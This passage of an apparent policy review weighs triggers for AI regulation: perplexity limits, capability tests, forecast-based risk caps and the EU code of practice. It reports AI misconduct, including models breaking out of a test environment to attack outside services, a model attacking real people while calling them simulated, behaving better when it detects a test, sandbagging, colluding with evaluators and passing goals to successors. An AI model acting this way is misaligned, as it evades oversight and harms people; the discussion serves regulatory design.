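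Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much a perplexity limit would slow progress, using open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent. If that held for the leading companies, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially since companies under a limit would work harder on the methods it still allowed.

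*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes how a company might cheat a perplexity limit. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing it, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from legitimate changes in how a company trains its models. A limit would also let companies stockpile better algorithms and use them all at once when it ended. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable third party enforces it, because they think companies could improve a flawed common standard over time.

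Perplexity seems more useful for deciding when to run other tests. Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how capable a model will be after pretraining. A regulator could therefore require a full set of capability tests when loss falls below an agreed level, without treating that level as dangerous.

### Testing before the danger arrives

A capability test can detect a capability only after a model has it. By the time testers find the capability, a thief may have copied the model, or the company may have used it internally for weeks. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. Tests required only before public release could have come too late to prevent this. IFP notes that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

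The usual reply is to test earlier and more often. METR's template calls for quick tests at set points during development as well as full tests, and has separate safeguards for developing a model, using it internally and releasing it. These tests catch many dangers before release. But a company that must secure a model before developing it still has to predict what the model will be able to do, which is one reason some people would let forecasts trigger duties directly.

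### Scores that understate ability

Capability tests also become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, was hard for AI models when researchers published it in 2020. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on it, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. Once all the leading models score around 90 percent, the test can no longer show which is more capable. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93 percent without cheating, and a legal cutoff of 95 percent would never apply to anyone.

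Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers provide a way to replace the metric as well as update its cutoff. A law could, for instance, define the dangerous ability and let an agency choose the test. This keeps the rule current but makes it less predictable, since a company could face new duties under a harder or better test even though its model had not changed.

A low score may also reflect a lack of effort by the testers. A model may fail a hacking challenge because nobody gave it the right software, or because it had one attempt when a criminal would give it a hundred. Companies have an incentive to test less thoroughly, since a lower score can mean lighter obligations. METR's template therefore requires outside assessments and state-of-the-art methods for bringing out a model's abilities.

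Outside testers need more access than an ordinary customer has. The AI Futures Project would have third parties test companies' internal models, and would keep some tests private so that developers could not train for them. IFP would place government staff inside the companies. These measures reduce the conflict of interest, but they rely on having enough skilled testers. Even with these measures, passing a test proves that a model has an ability, while failing one may only mean that the testers did not find it.

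### Models that notice the test

That asymmetry matters more when models can tell they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a related problem. The institute's tests of models before release show that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

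A model's awareness that it is being tested matters for regulation only if it changes the result. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure this effect in Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test shaped the model's choices. The judge linked this awareness to a specific choice or action in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

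An informal experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Adding the line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but cut that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The comparison covers only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

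These results concern how models behave, while capability triggers depend on what models can do. A model that cheats less under observation has not necessarily hidden any skill. But a model that acts differently when it detects a test could in principle also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and a company could train it to do so to avoid a stricter tier.

The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect sandbagging in tests of AI research. They could train the model further on such tasks and see whether its score rises. If the model is hiding a skill, a little training may bring it out, while a model without the skill should need much more. AI systems could also review the company's research records for signs that it had trained the model to underperform. Both methods require a kind of access to the model and the company's records that customers do not have.

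Testers should be wary of dismissing a bad result because the model thought the situation was unreal. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an AISI security test in which Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people outside the test. In replays, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe it is in a simulation. A regulator could apply similar caution to capability tests. Any tester's high score could trigger a duty, while a low score could justify an exemption only if it came from outside testers who had been able to train the model further.

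## The case for letting forecasts trigger obligations

Securing an AI company's computers against theft might take four months. If the company starts only after a test in March shows that a new model can carry out serious cyberattacks, it will be exposed until July. To be ready in March, it would have had to start in November, when it could only predict what the model would be able to do. Supporters of forecast-based triggers would legally require the company to start work on the basis of that prediction.

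### Why act on a prediction

Abaluck argues that duties tied to demonstrated abilities may come too late, because a dangerous change can happen first in an ability that nobody is measuring. Forecasters can allow for this by raising their estimates of the risk when a company's research is moving unusually fast, or when its staff no longer understand why a training method works, even if no test has shown a problem yet.

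Tying obligations to forecasts gives companies more reason to make their models safer, because a forecast can fall. If a company fixes a weakness in how it monitors a model, for instance, the forecast could drop enough to free the company from an obligation. Under a compute threshold, a company that spends heavily on safeguards starts with the same obligations as one that spends nothing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, such as how carefully they train a model and whether they are willing to hold it back. An assessor can weigh these choices, along with the chance that somebody steals the model, and express the result as one probability. That probability is the p in the break-even formula, so a regulator with a good estimate of it would no longer need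 compute or test scores as substitutes.

### Abaluck's automated evaluators

Abaluck would have AI models do most of the forecasting. A government agency or its contractor would build several "evaluators" on top of leading AI models. Companies above a compute or capability threshold would have to keep auditable records and give the evaluators read-only access to their code, training runs and research notes. The plan therefore still needs an ordinary threshold to decide which companies to watch, and the forecast then determines what those companies may do.

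This access creates a problem because an evaluator built on Anthropic's Claude might be reading OpenAI's code. Abaluck proposes running the evaluators on highly secure computers with no outside connection and releasing only their probabilities and a sealed explanation for the regulator. Companies would not know which models were evaluating them, which should make it harder for their own AI systems to collude with the evaluators. A company that deliberately hid important information could lose its permission to train or release frontier models.

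Each evaluator would estimate the chance of particular disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company carried on with its plans. Abaluck wants every question to be as precise as a prediction-market contract, and provides a template with five parts. Here is how it might work for an invented question about cyberattacks:

| Part of the question | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Condition | A company releases its next model by March 1, 2027, without checking the identity of users who want help with hacking |
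| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted attack cuts off power to at least one million people for a day or more |
| Deadline | September 1, 2027 |
| Place and population | Anywhere in the world |
| Causal role of the model | The attack would not have happened without the model, or the model contributed substantially |

Leaving out part of the question can change the answer a great deal. Without the condition, for example, a forecaster might assume that the company will check its users' identities and so give a low probability. The company could then cite that low probability as a reason to skip the checks.

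The law would also have to specify which time horizon counts, and Abaluck does not choose one. Suppose evaluators put the chance of a disaster at 0.1 percent within one month, 0.4 percent within three, 1 percent within six and 4 percent within twelve. Most of the risk is in the second half of the year, so there is still time to prepare. A 2 percent cutoff would trigger the duty now if it applied to the 12-month forecast, but not if it applied to a shorter one.

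Since the evaluators would track many dangers, Abaluck wants a rule, fixed in advance, for turning their forecasts into one headline number. His example is to take the highest probability. This is simple, but it can greatly understate the total risk. If ten independent disasters each have a 0.5 percent chance, the chance of at least one is about 4.9 percent, but the headline number is still 0.5 percent. He also does not specify how to combine the forecasts of evaluators who disagree about the same disaster.

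If the headline number passes the cutoff, Abaluck thinks the most natural response is to pause further frontier development while human auditors examine the company. For the pause to end, the forecast must fall, and that forecast has to assume that work resumes. A pause reduces the danger while it lasts, so a forecast that assumed the pause would continue could fall at once and end it too early.

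Abaluck would require the evaluators to show that they can forecast accurately before any of this took effect. They would first have to use their inside information to beat public forecasts of ordinary events, such as release dates, benchmark results and changes in a company's valuation. They would then have to predict developments more closely related to catastrophe, such as how well AI models can improve other models. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made the training of a small neural network about 52 times faster, while a skilled human made it four times faster. Evaluators could try to predict the results of the same exercise with larger networks. They could also predict how well a model solves problems in a biology laboratory or persuades people to buy a product.

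On all these questions, the evaluators would have to beat superforecasters or prediction markets. Until they could at least match superforecasters, human forecasts would supplement theirs. In June 2026 Abaluck judged that the best models forecast about as well as the median member of the public and still worse than superforecasters. Passing these tests would show that inside access improves forecasts of AI progress, but not that it improves forecasts of disasters.

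### A monthly cap on risk

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a cap on existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control of its future. The government would require several outside assessors to examine each frontier company, with an employee's access to its systems. Each assessor would estimate the existential risk the company's work would create over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company to stay below a limit such as 1 percent a month.

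Abaluck's tripwire leads to a pause, but under this cap a company could choose how to reduce its risk. If a company caught a model trying to pass its goals on to its successor, it could withdraw that model and keep working with safer ones. It could also switch to an algorithm that was a tenth as efficient but easier to monitor. Companies would have a reason to agree on such a switch, because it would reduce the risk at all of them. The AI Futures Project prefers this cap to limiting the computation available for research, partly because a fixed limit causes most of its delay while models are still fairly weak. The project would rather have the extra time later, when models are more dangerous but also more useful for safety research.

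The 1 percent figure comes from a worked example. The AI Futures Project assumes that, at full speed, it would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. It puts the risk of an irreversible AI takeover during that time at 75 percent, and estimates that a risk cap could reduce this to around 40 percent without letting China overtake the United States. With three companies, 18 months is 54 company-months. If each carries a 1 percent risk, provided that no takeover has happened before, the total is:

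1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 0.42, or about 42 percent

The AI Futures Project treats 1 percent as an average and would set the actual limit higher, since the early months should be safer. It acknowledges that even 1 percent is far higher than the limits in aviation, but thinks companies might find it extremely difficult to meet.

A monthly cap limits the total risk only if something also limits the number of months. If companies slowed down to comply and took 30 months instead of 18, a 1 percent risk in each of the 90 company-months would produce a total risk of about 60 percent. Keeping the total at 40 percent would then require a monthly average of about 0.57 percent.

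Assessors now have some of the access they would need. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has started giving METR employee-like access, and METR will publish its risk assessments. In one resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. An earlier pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The AI Futures Project points out that this report contained no numerical estimate of risk, which a cap would require.

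### When the averaging rule decides the outcome

If the cap on a company's risk is 1 percent, three assessors might estimate its risk next month at 0.4, 0.9 and 2.4 percent. The company is over the cap by the mean estimate, 1.23 percent, but under it by the median, 0.9 percent.

A good argument for the mean is that if a regulator thinks each assessor has a one-in-three chance of being right, the mean of 1.23 percent is the probability of disaster, which the break-even formula requires. But when risks are small, extreme estimates mostly pull the mean upward, because an estimate can be several points too high but cannot go below zero. If the most optimistic assessor changed 0.4 percent to zero, the mean would still be 1.1 percent. If the most pessimistic one came down to 1.6 percent, the mean would fall to 0.97 percent and the company could carry on, so the company has an obvious reason to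 lobby that assessor.

The weights matter just as much in the AI Futures Project's weighted average. If the two lower estimates get equal weight, the company exceeds the cap whenever the most pessimistic assessor has more than 20 percent of the weight. Using the same weights everywhere at least prevents a government from giving that assessor 10 percent at one company and 30 percent at another, which would put the first company's risk at about 0.8 percent and the second's at about 1.2 percent even if the estimates were identical.

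### Why the limit should move with the evidence

Abaluck sees conditional forecasts as a way to set appropriate "speed limits" for AI development. The idea has some support in economic theory. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study how a regulator should control a company that is scaling up a technology when nobody knows whether it is good or bad. In their model, people can learn about the technology by scaling it up, which is risky because scaling is irreversible, or by waiting, which delays the benefits.

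In the model, the company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to gamble. If society's payoff is v, the company's is g(v), where g is an increasing convex function with g(0) = 0. For example, the company could capture an outsized share of the gains or bear only part of the losses. The regulator may use taxes, caps or both. An adaptive speed limit caps how far the company may scale the technology by each date, and the cap changes as the regulator learns more. Koh and Sanguanmoo set it at the level the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly.

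Their first theorem is that no other policy has a better worst case, whatever the company might learn and however strong its taste for risk. A simplified example with a single decision shows why. Suppose society gains 10 if the technology is good and loses 30 if it is bad, while the company gains 10 or loses 10. Society should go ahead if the technology has more than a 75 percent chance of being good, but the company will go ahead at anything above 50 percent. A regulator who puts the chance at 80 percent therefore permits the technology.

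If the company holds back anyway, it must have private information that puts the chance at 50 percent or less, and society is better off for its caution. So giving the company freedom below the limit can only help, compared with having the regulator decide alone. The regulator cannot guarantee more than it could achieve alone, because the company may have no extra information. The full proof must cover many periods, in which a company may also go slowly to keep its options open.

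The second theorem applies when the technology has a finite number of levels. Among the policies with the best worst case, only the adaptive speed limit is time-consistent, meaning the regulator never reaches a point where another policy would be at least as good in every case and better in some. Time consistency matters for AI because companies may ignore a threatened pause if they expect the government to back down.

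These results favor limits that move with the evidence over fixed ones, but they don't specifically support aggregated forecasts. The limit depends on what the regulator knows, so a crowd's forecast matters only as far as the regulator learns something from it. A cap that officials adjusted after each round of capability tests could also be an adaptive speed limit. The theory does suggest that inside access is valuable. In the example, if the company privately puts the chance at 60 percent, it will go ahead and society will lose on average. The regulator can prevent this only by finding out what the company knows, which would be the job of Abaluck's evaluators.

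The assumptions fit AI only in part. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, but a company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, and the AI Futures Project counts on companies doing so. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model also has only one company, so it leaves out races between rivals. They suggest that AI may still be some distance from warranting any policy action.

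### Whether a regulator can limit both risk and delay

The AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies stopped, China would take about a year to catch up. A government that wants to stay ahead therefore has to limit delay as well as risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) finds that whether it can promise both depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

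In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models and safety research. At any time, the risk of catastrophe is:

(risk from running the current model + risk from moving to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge. The risk halves each time S rises by about 0.69, and knowledge gained early also lowers the risk from later models. Gan takes most of the numbers from the AI Futures Project's example and sets the ceiling at about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies.

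Without any safety knowledge, the risk from running the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so it would have to be halved about 5.8 times. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan treats as normal, so the company would need at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the 12 of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as normal (17.2 divided by 30), the company could not learn enough in time, and no rule would allow both promises to be kept.

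Gan also describes a plan that works if productivity is at least 0.69 times normal. The company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then repeats its original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so research that would have taken half of the company's computing power now takes an eighth, and the rest can go to more safety research. At 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. Gan doesn't establish whether any plan can keep both promises if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

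If safety research proves less productive than expected, a risk ceiling leads to longer delays. Gan's simulated ceiling requires 25 months of delay at half the normal productivity and 52 months at a quarter. Under rules that fix how companies divide their computing power, development stays on schedule but the risk varies. Abaluck's pause, like the ceiling, could last for years if researchers learned little, because it ends only when resuming work looks safer. A government that would not tolerate a four-year delay would eventually have to raise the cutoff or abandon the rule.

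A ceiling also guarantees less than the 8 percent figure might suggest. If the risk stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, the total risk would be 77 percent. Gan notes that a budget would limit total risk directly, though it would have the same problem with the deadline.

All of these figures depend on judgments. Gan calculated normal productivity from the AI Futures Project's guess that a risk cap would reduce the danger from 75 to 40 percent, treating the cap as a 12-month pause. Many experts think the danger is much smaller, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. If the risk at full speed were 10 percent and everything else stayed the same, including the ceiling, the final model would need about two halvings instead of six, which would make it much easier to keep both promises.

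### What the proposals leave open

Neither proposal settles the cutoff. Abaluck is sure only about extreme cases, such as a risk of extinction above 10 percent within a year, which he thinks would require immediate action. The AI Futures Project's example cap would let one company create a takeover risk of about 11 percent a year, and three companies together about 30 percent. A takeover might not kill everyone, but this cap still seems hard to reconcile with Abaluck's view. One reason for the gap is that the AI Futures Project based its cap on what it thought the United States could achieve if China did not slow down, rather than on what people should accept. Existing law offers little help because, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major framework for regulating AI has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms.

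The AI Futures Project now favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, without waiting for a forecast to reach any cutoff, and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A risk cap could still be useful under a negotiated slowdown, which would allow more time to build up competent assessors.

Someone must also choose which events the forecasts cover. A takeover could happen in many small steps, and the AI Futures Project gives several points at which assessors might say it had occurred. If they wait until a billion people are dead, governments may already have lost the power to intervene. They could instead say it has occurred when a company's chief executive can no longer turn off its data center. This definition is more useful as a warning, but it is harder to agree on and still somewhat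 vague. Lists of events also have gaps, and a danger that nobody thought to include cannot trigger an obligation. The AI Futures Project would use several limits, for harms ranging from catastrophes to extinction.

It is also unclear who would appoint the forecasters. Abaluck would put a government agency or its contractor in charge, while the AI Futures Project suggests that the government might certify independent assessors, much as it approves the bodies that accredit colleges. The project also warns that a hostile government could abuse a system based on judgment more easily than fixed limits on computation. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found general agreement among 166 experts that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. With a forecast-based trigger, that principle would also have to apply to choosing the assessors and their weights. In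 the example with three assessors, cutting the most pessimistic one's weight from 25 to 15 percent would bring the company back under the cap.

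## The case for using forecasts as advice

Changing one assessor's weight matters less if the forecast can't trigger a duty by itself. Supporters of a middle position would use forecasts to choose cutoffs, schedule reviews and prepare for dangers, but would let only a test result or an accountable official's decision trigger a duty. Koessler and colleagues argued for this in 2024, and the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI works similarly.

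### Why risk is the better measure

Safety rules exist to limit harm, and a risk threshold sets that limit directly. Koessler and colleagues also value it because it lets a regulator treat different dangers alike. A regulator could set the limits for hacking and for biology at the same expected number of deaths, whereas capability cutoffs chosen separately might allow ten times more risk in one field than in the other. A company that has named its limit in advance also can't so easily decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable.

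British nuclear regulators use two limits. They treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, operators must reduce the risk until going further would cost grossly more than it was worth. Dutch nuclear rules are especially strict about large accidents. For an accident that kills 10 × N people, the highest acceptable probability per year is:

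10^−5 / N²

The limit is therefore 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident with 10 deaths, but 1 in a billion for one with 1,000 deaths (N = 100). Other regulators have set very different limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Ehrhart and colleagues in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

Most industries apply risk limits directly, as aviation does with its limit per flight-hour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses its safety goals indirectly, to judge whether nuclear plants in general need a new requirement. Koessler and colleagues want AI companies and regulators to use risk limits mainly in this way, because they don't trust risk estimates enough to base individual decisions on them.

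They distrust the estimates mostly because evidence is missing. Few AI disasters or near-disasters have happened, so estimates have to come from models and expert judgment. Researchers also don't understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on attackers and society's weak points. A binding limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates.

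### From a risk limit to a test score

Koessler and colleagues describe three steps for turning a risk limit into a capability cutoff. The regulator or company sets the limit, maps the ways a model could lead to the harm, and works out which level of capability would push the risk over the limit.

Suppose a regulator will let AI add at most 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack. Suppose also that experts expect two serious attempts a year, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success without AI. The yearly chance without AI is then about 0.2 percent, and the limit allows it to rise to 0.4 percent, which would make each attempt twice as likely to succeed. If an AI model helps only with growing the pathogen, a step that attackers now manage 20 percent of the time, it reaches the limit when it raises that figure to 40 percent. Testers could look for an effect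 of this size in a laboratory study with harmless organisms.

If experts expected 20 attempts a year, the yearly chance would already be about 2 percent, and the same allowance would put the cutoff at 22 percent. If they expected two attempts a year, and safeguards kept half of the attackers from using the model, the cutoff would be 60 percent. So the forecast matters a great deal when the regulator chooses the cutoff. Once the cutoff is set, the company knows which result it has to stay below, and a new forecast the next week does not change its duties.

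In 2024 companies seemed to leave out much of this calculation. Koessler and colleagues found that they mostly asked whether an ability could cause great harm, without asking how likely that harm was, which can make cutoffs too strict. But Koessler and colleagues don't think the calculation alone should decide the cutoff. A company might keep a cutoff that the calculation suggests is too loose if the ability brings large benefits or if the company has good reasons to doubt the estimate. That is sensible when the estimates are poor, though a company that wants to release a model can usually find a reason to doubt them.

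### Whether the estimates are now good enough

Koessler and colleagues would give risk estimates a more direct role once the estimates become more reliable. They don't say how reliable is enough, but they think the standard should be higher when a decision depends more heavily on the estimate. On that view, a forecast could be reliable enough to justify bringing a test forward long before it was reliable enough to justify stopping a training run.

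Some of the missing evidence is becoming available. Under the EU code, companies must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and include any related pattern of near misses. METR's access at Anthropic also narrows the gap between what companies and outsiders know. But better access has not yet produced numbers that people agree on, and AISI has found that models are becoming harder to monitor.

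The condition will be easiest to meet for forecasts that somebody can check within months, such as forecasts of when a company's models will pass a hacking test. A few years of results would show how far to trust them. Forecasts of catastrophe, which a risk threshold depends on, may never build up such a record.

### The forecast clause in the EU's code

The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign and follow it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a page from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the part on safety and security.

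That part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires forecasts under Measure 1.1. For each risk it divides into tiers, a company must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on aggregated forecasts, surveys and estimates made with other companies. It must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The tiers must be defined by capabilities and may also include risk estimates, which is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommended.

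METR's template includes a form for these estimates, with the figures left blank for companies to fill in. The company states the probability that its models will exceed its current hacking tier within a certain number of months, gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for how long that will take, and explains its reasoning. Suppose a company wrote 4, 10 and 30 months, and needed four months to secure its computers. Even if it started at once, there would be a 10 percent chance that its models would exceed the tier before its computers were secure. If it waited six months before starting, the chance would be 50 percent.

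Measure 1.1 attaches no consequence to any of these dates, but other parts of the chapter require companies to act on forecasts. Companies must reassess their safety framework at least once a year, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe it will become inadequate, for example because a model is likely to develop new abilities. Under Measure 4.2, if a company can reasonably foresee that the risks from a model will soon be unacceptable, it must take appropriate steps, such as adding safeguards or restricting the release, before it proceeds.

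So a forecast can already trigger a duty under the code, but the code sets no numerical threshold for this, and the company makes the first judgment itself. A company that records a short timeline gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a reason to ask why it has not prepared. Companies therefore have some incentive to record a long one.

### Pooling the companies' estimates

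The signatories discussed this measure at a meeting on March 27, 2026. According to *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a summary by CADE, a project on civil society and digital policy, they considered combining different companies' estimates into an industry-wide view. Companies could update this view regularly and use it in their risk assessments. Research organizations presented forecasting methods, and more work was to follow on how to apply them. CADE's summary of the next meeting, on July 17, does not mention a pooled forecast.

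The signatories would have to decide what the pooled number means. Suppose three companies each see a 30 percent chance that their own models will pass the next hacking tier within a year. The average is 30 percent, but a government preparing for attacks wants to know whether *any* company will pass it. If the three outcomes are independent, that chance is:

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66, or 66 percent

If the companies all depend on the same research advance, so that they pass the tier together or not at all, the chance that any of them passes it is still 30 percent. A regulator therefore needs each company's reasoning as well as its forecast, and companies may not want to show either to rivals.

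Pooling could also weaken safeguards. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes how the July meeting dealt with clauses that let a company consider changing its safety approach because competitors are deploying more capable and possibly unsafe models. The AI Office wanted companies to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances. Every company would learn from a pooled forecast how soon its rivals expect to pass a tier, and might then be more tempted to use the clauses. Koessler and colleagues saw a similar danger in 2024. If companies measure their own risk against the risk they expect from competitors, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

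### Designs between advice and a trigger

A law that requires a company to notify its regulator when an estimate is high could also give the regulator a veto or require its permission, as Koessler and colleagues suggest. A law could instead use the forecast to require a public review or more frequent reporting, or to impose a duty unless an official objects and gives reasons.

| Design | What a high forecast does | If the official does nothing |
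|---|---|---|
| Public review | The agency must publish a review by a deadline | No new duty starts, but the agency has broken the law |
| Shorter reporting interval | The company reports every month instead of every six | Monthly reports continue |
| Veto | The company notifies the regulator before a release | The release goes ahead |
| Permission | The company asks for approval | The release waits |
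| Duty by default | A duty starts in 30 days unless an official objects with reasons | The duty starts |

The last column matters because officials are often busy, short of staff or afraid of a lawsuit. A veto and a permission requirement give the regulator the same formal power, but if the regulator doesn't act, a proposal goes ahead under a veto and is blocked under a permission requirement.

Shorter reporting intervals are probably the easiest of these to defend. Under the EU code, companies generally have to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. If a model gained a dangerous ability at a random point between updates, a regulator relying on them would learn of it three months later on average. Monthly reports would reduce this delay to about two weeks. They also cost little, so their break-even probability is low.

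Because the duty would apply by default, an official who wants to overrule the forecast would have to publish a reason, and legislators could later check whether it held up. The official may have good grounds, for example if a forecaster misread the question or the company has fixed the problem since the last round.

A law could also use two limits, as British nuclear regulation does. A duty would start automatically if the estimate was above the upper limit, and an official would decide whether to impose it if the estimate fell between the two. This tolerates a good deal of error because the British limits are a hundredfold apart. If the estimate is 1 in 100,000, the true figure could be almost ten times higher or lower and still fall between them. But an equally wide band for AI might contain nearly every estimate, leaving the official to decide nearly every case.

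### Ignored advice and automatic advice

People who want binding triggers object that officials can ignore advice, as donors did for months before the 2011 famine in Somalia. Koessler and colleagues' own arguments partly support this objection. They favor risk thresholds in part because a threshold ensures that somebody acts on an estimate and stops companies from deciding afterwards what level of risk is acceptable. A threshold that only informs the decision loses much of both benefits.

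People who distrust forecasts have the opposite worry, that officials may follow the forecast every time and so make it a trigger in practice. If an official imposes a duty because of a 3 percent forecast of disaster and no disaster comes, nobody can show that the duty was unnecessary, but an official who overrules the forecast will be blamed if disaster comes. Calling the forecast a threshold and not a trigger, as central banks have done with some of their numbers, would not change that. An advisory forecast that officials always follow could even be worse than a legally binding one, because a statute that made the forecast binding would at least have to specify who makes it, how to combine the estimates and how a company can appeal.

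Each problem matters more for some duties than for others. If a forecast automatically triggers monthly reports, a false alarm causes some unnecessary paperwork, so there is little reason to let an official block the requirement. If it triggers a pause, a false alarm might cost billions, so it makes sense to have an official check the forecast first, even at the risk of wrongly dismissing it. In either case, the agency could publish how often its officials depart from the forecast and why. If they never do in 20 or 30 cases, legislators should ask whether the officials are using their own judgment.

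### Building the capacity to regulate later

For now, Koessler and colleagues want companies and regulators to practice estimating risks, study how far they can rely on the estimates, and collect data on near misses and small-scale harm. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter asked the Commission for something similar. In a statement accompanying the chapter, they complained that it is "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow the frontier of AI development and work out what it means for the office. They wanted a foresight unit with a strong technical record, and supported expanding the AI safety unit to 100 people.

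They also recommended updating the code regularly, such as every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow almost elevenfold between reviews. A forecast that several companies will pass the next tier within eight months could prompt an earlier review, and no company would face a new duty just because the forecast was high.

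Building capacity first makes sense if the capacity will be ready before the danger arrives. A regulator that needs a year to hire experts and another to write a rule has to start two years ahead. Legislators could save some of that time by passing the stronger powers now and letting an official activate them once forecasts had proved accurate on questions with known answers. They would have to specify in the law what track record is good enough, or the official could keep saying that the forecasts were not ready.

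## How accurate are forecasts of AI progress and AI harm?

Plenty of evidence exists on the accuracy of forecasts about events a few months away, which AI models now predict about as well as skilled people do. Forecasts of AI milestones have been less accurate, mostly because they predicted the milestones would come later than they did. Forecasts of catastrophes have almost no track record to check, although a risk cap or a pause would depend on them.

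### Events a few months away

Crowds forecast ordinary events well. *The knowability of the future*, a study of about one million resolved prediction-market contracts, found that events priced at a given probability happened at about that rate. But EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports that the researchers also found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) cites work by Page and Clemen in which traders overpriced unlikely outcomes, especially distant ones. If traders also overprice AI disasters, a market could trigger duties too often, and thin trading would add other errors.

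Metaculus runs regular contests between its professional forecasters and AI forecasting bots. In the spring 2026 round, which *FutureEval Spring Results* describes, ten professionals and the bots answered 99 of the same questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. The professionals had three days per question and could discuss it. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, combined each team's forecasts, and compared the probabilities the two teams had given to what actually happened:

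Score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

In the second quarter of 2025, forecasting bots averaged a score of −20 against professional forecasters, meaning that they typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. For comparison, if the bots gave 60 percent to an event that happened and the professionals gave it 66 percent, the bots would score about −9.5. By spring 2026 the bots' average was −1.25. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a gap of only 0.26 points in the next round. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than 90 percent of the time.

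A statistical tie doesn't prove that the teams are equal, and the 95 percent interval for the spring round, −4.87 to 2.37, is consistent with a modest human lead. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot in the summer.

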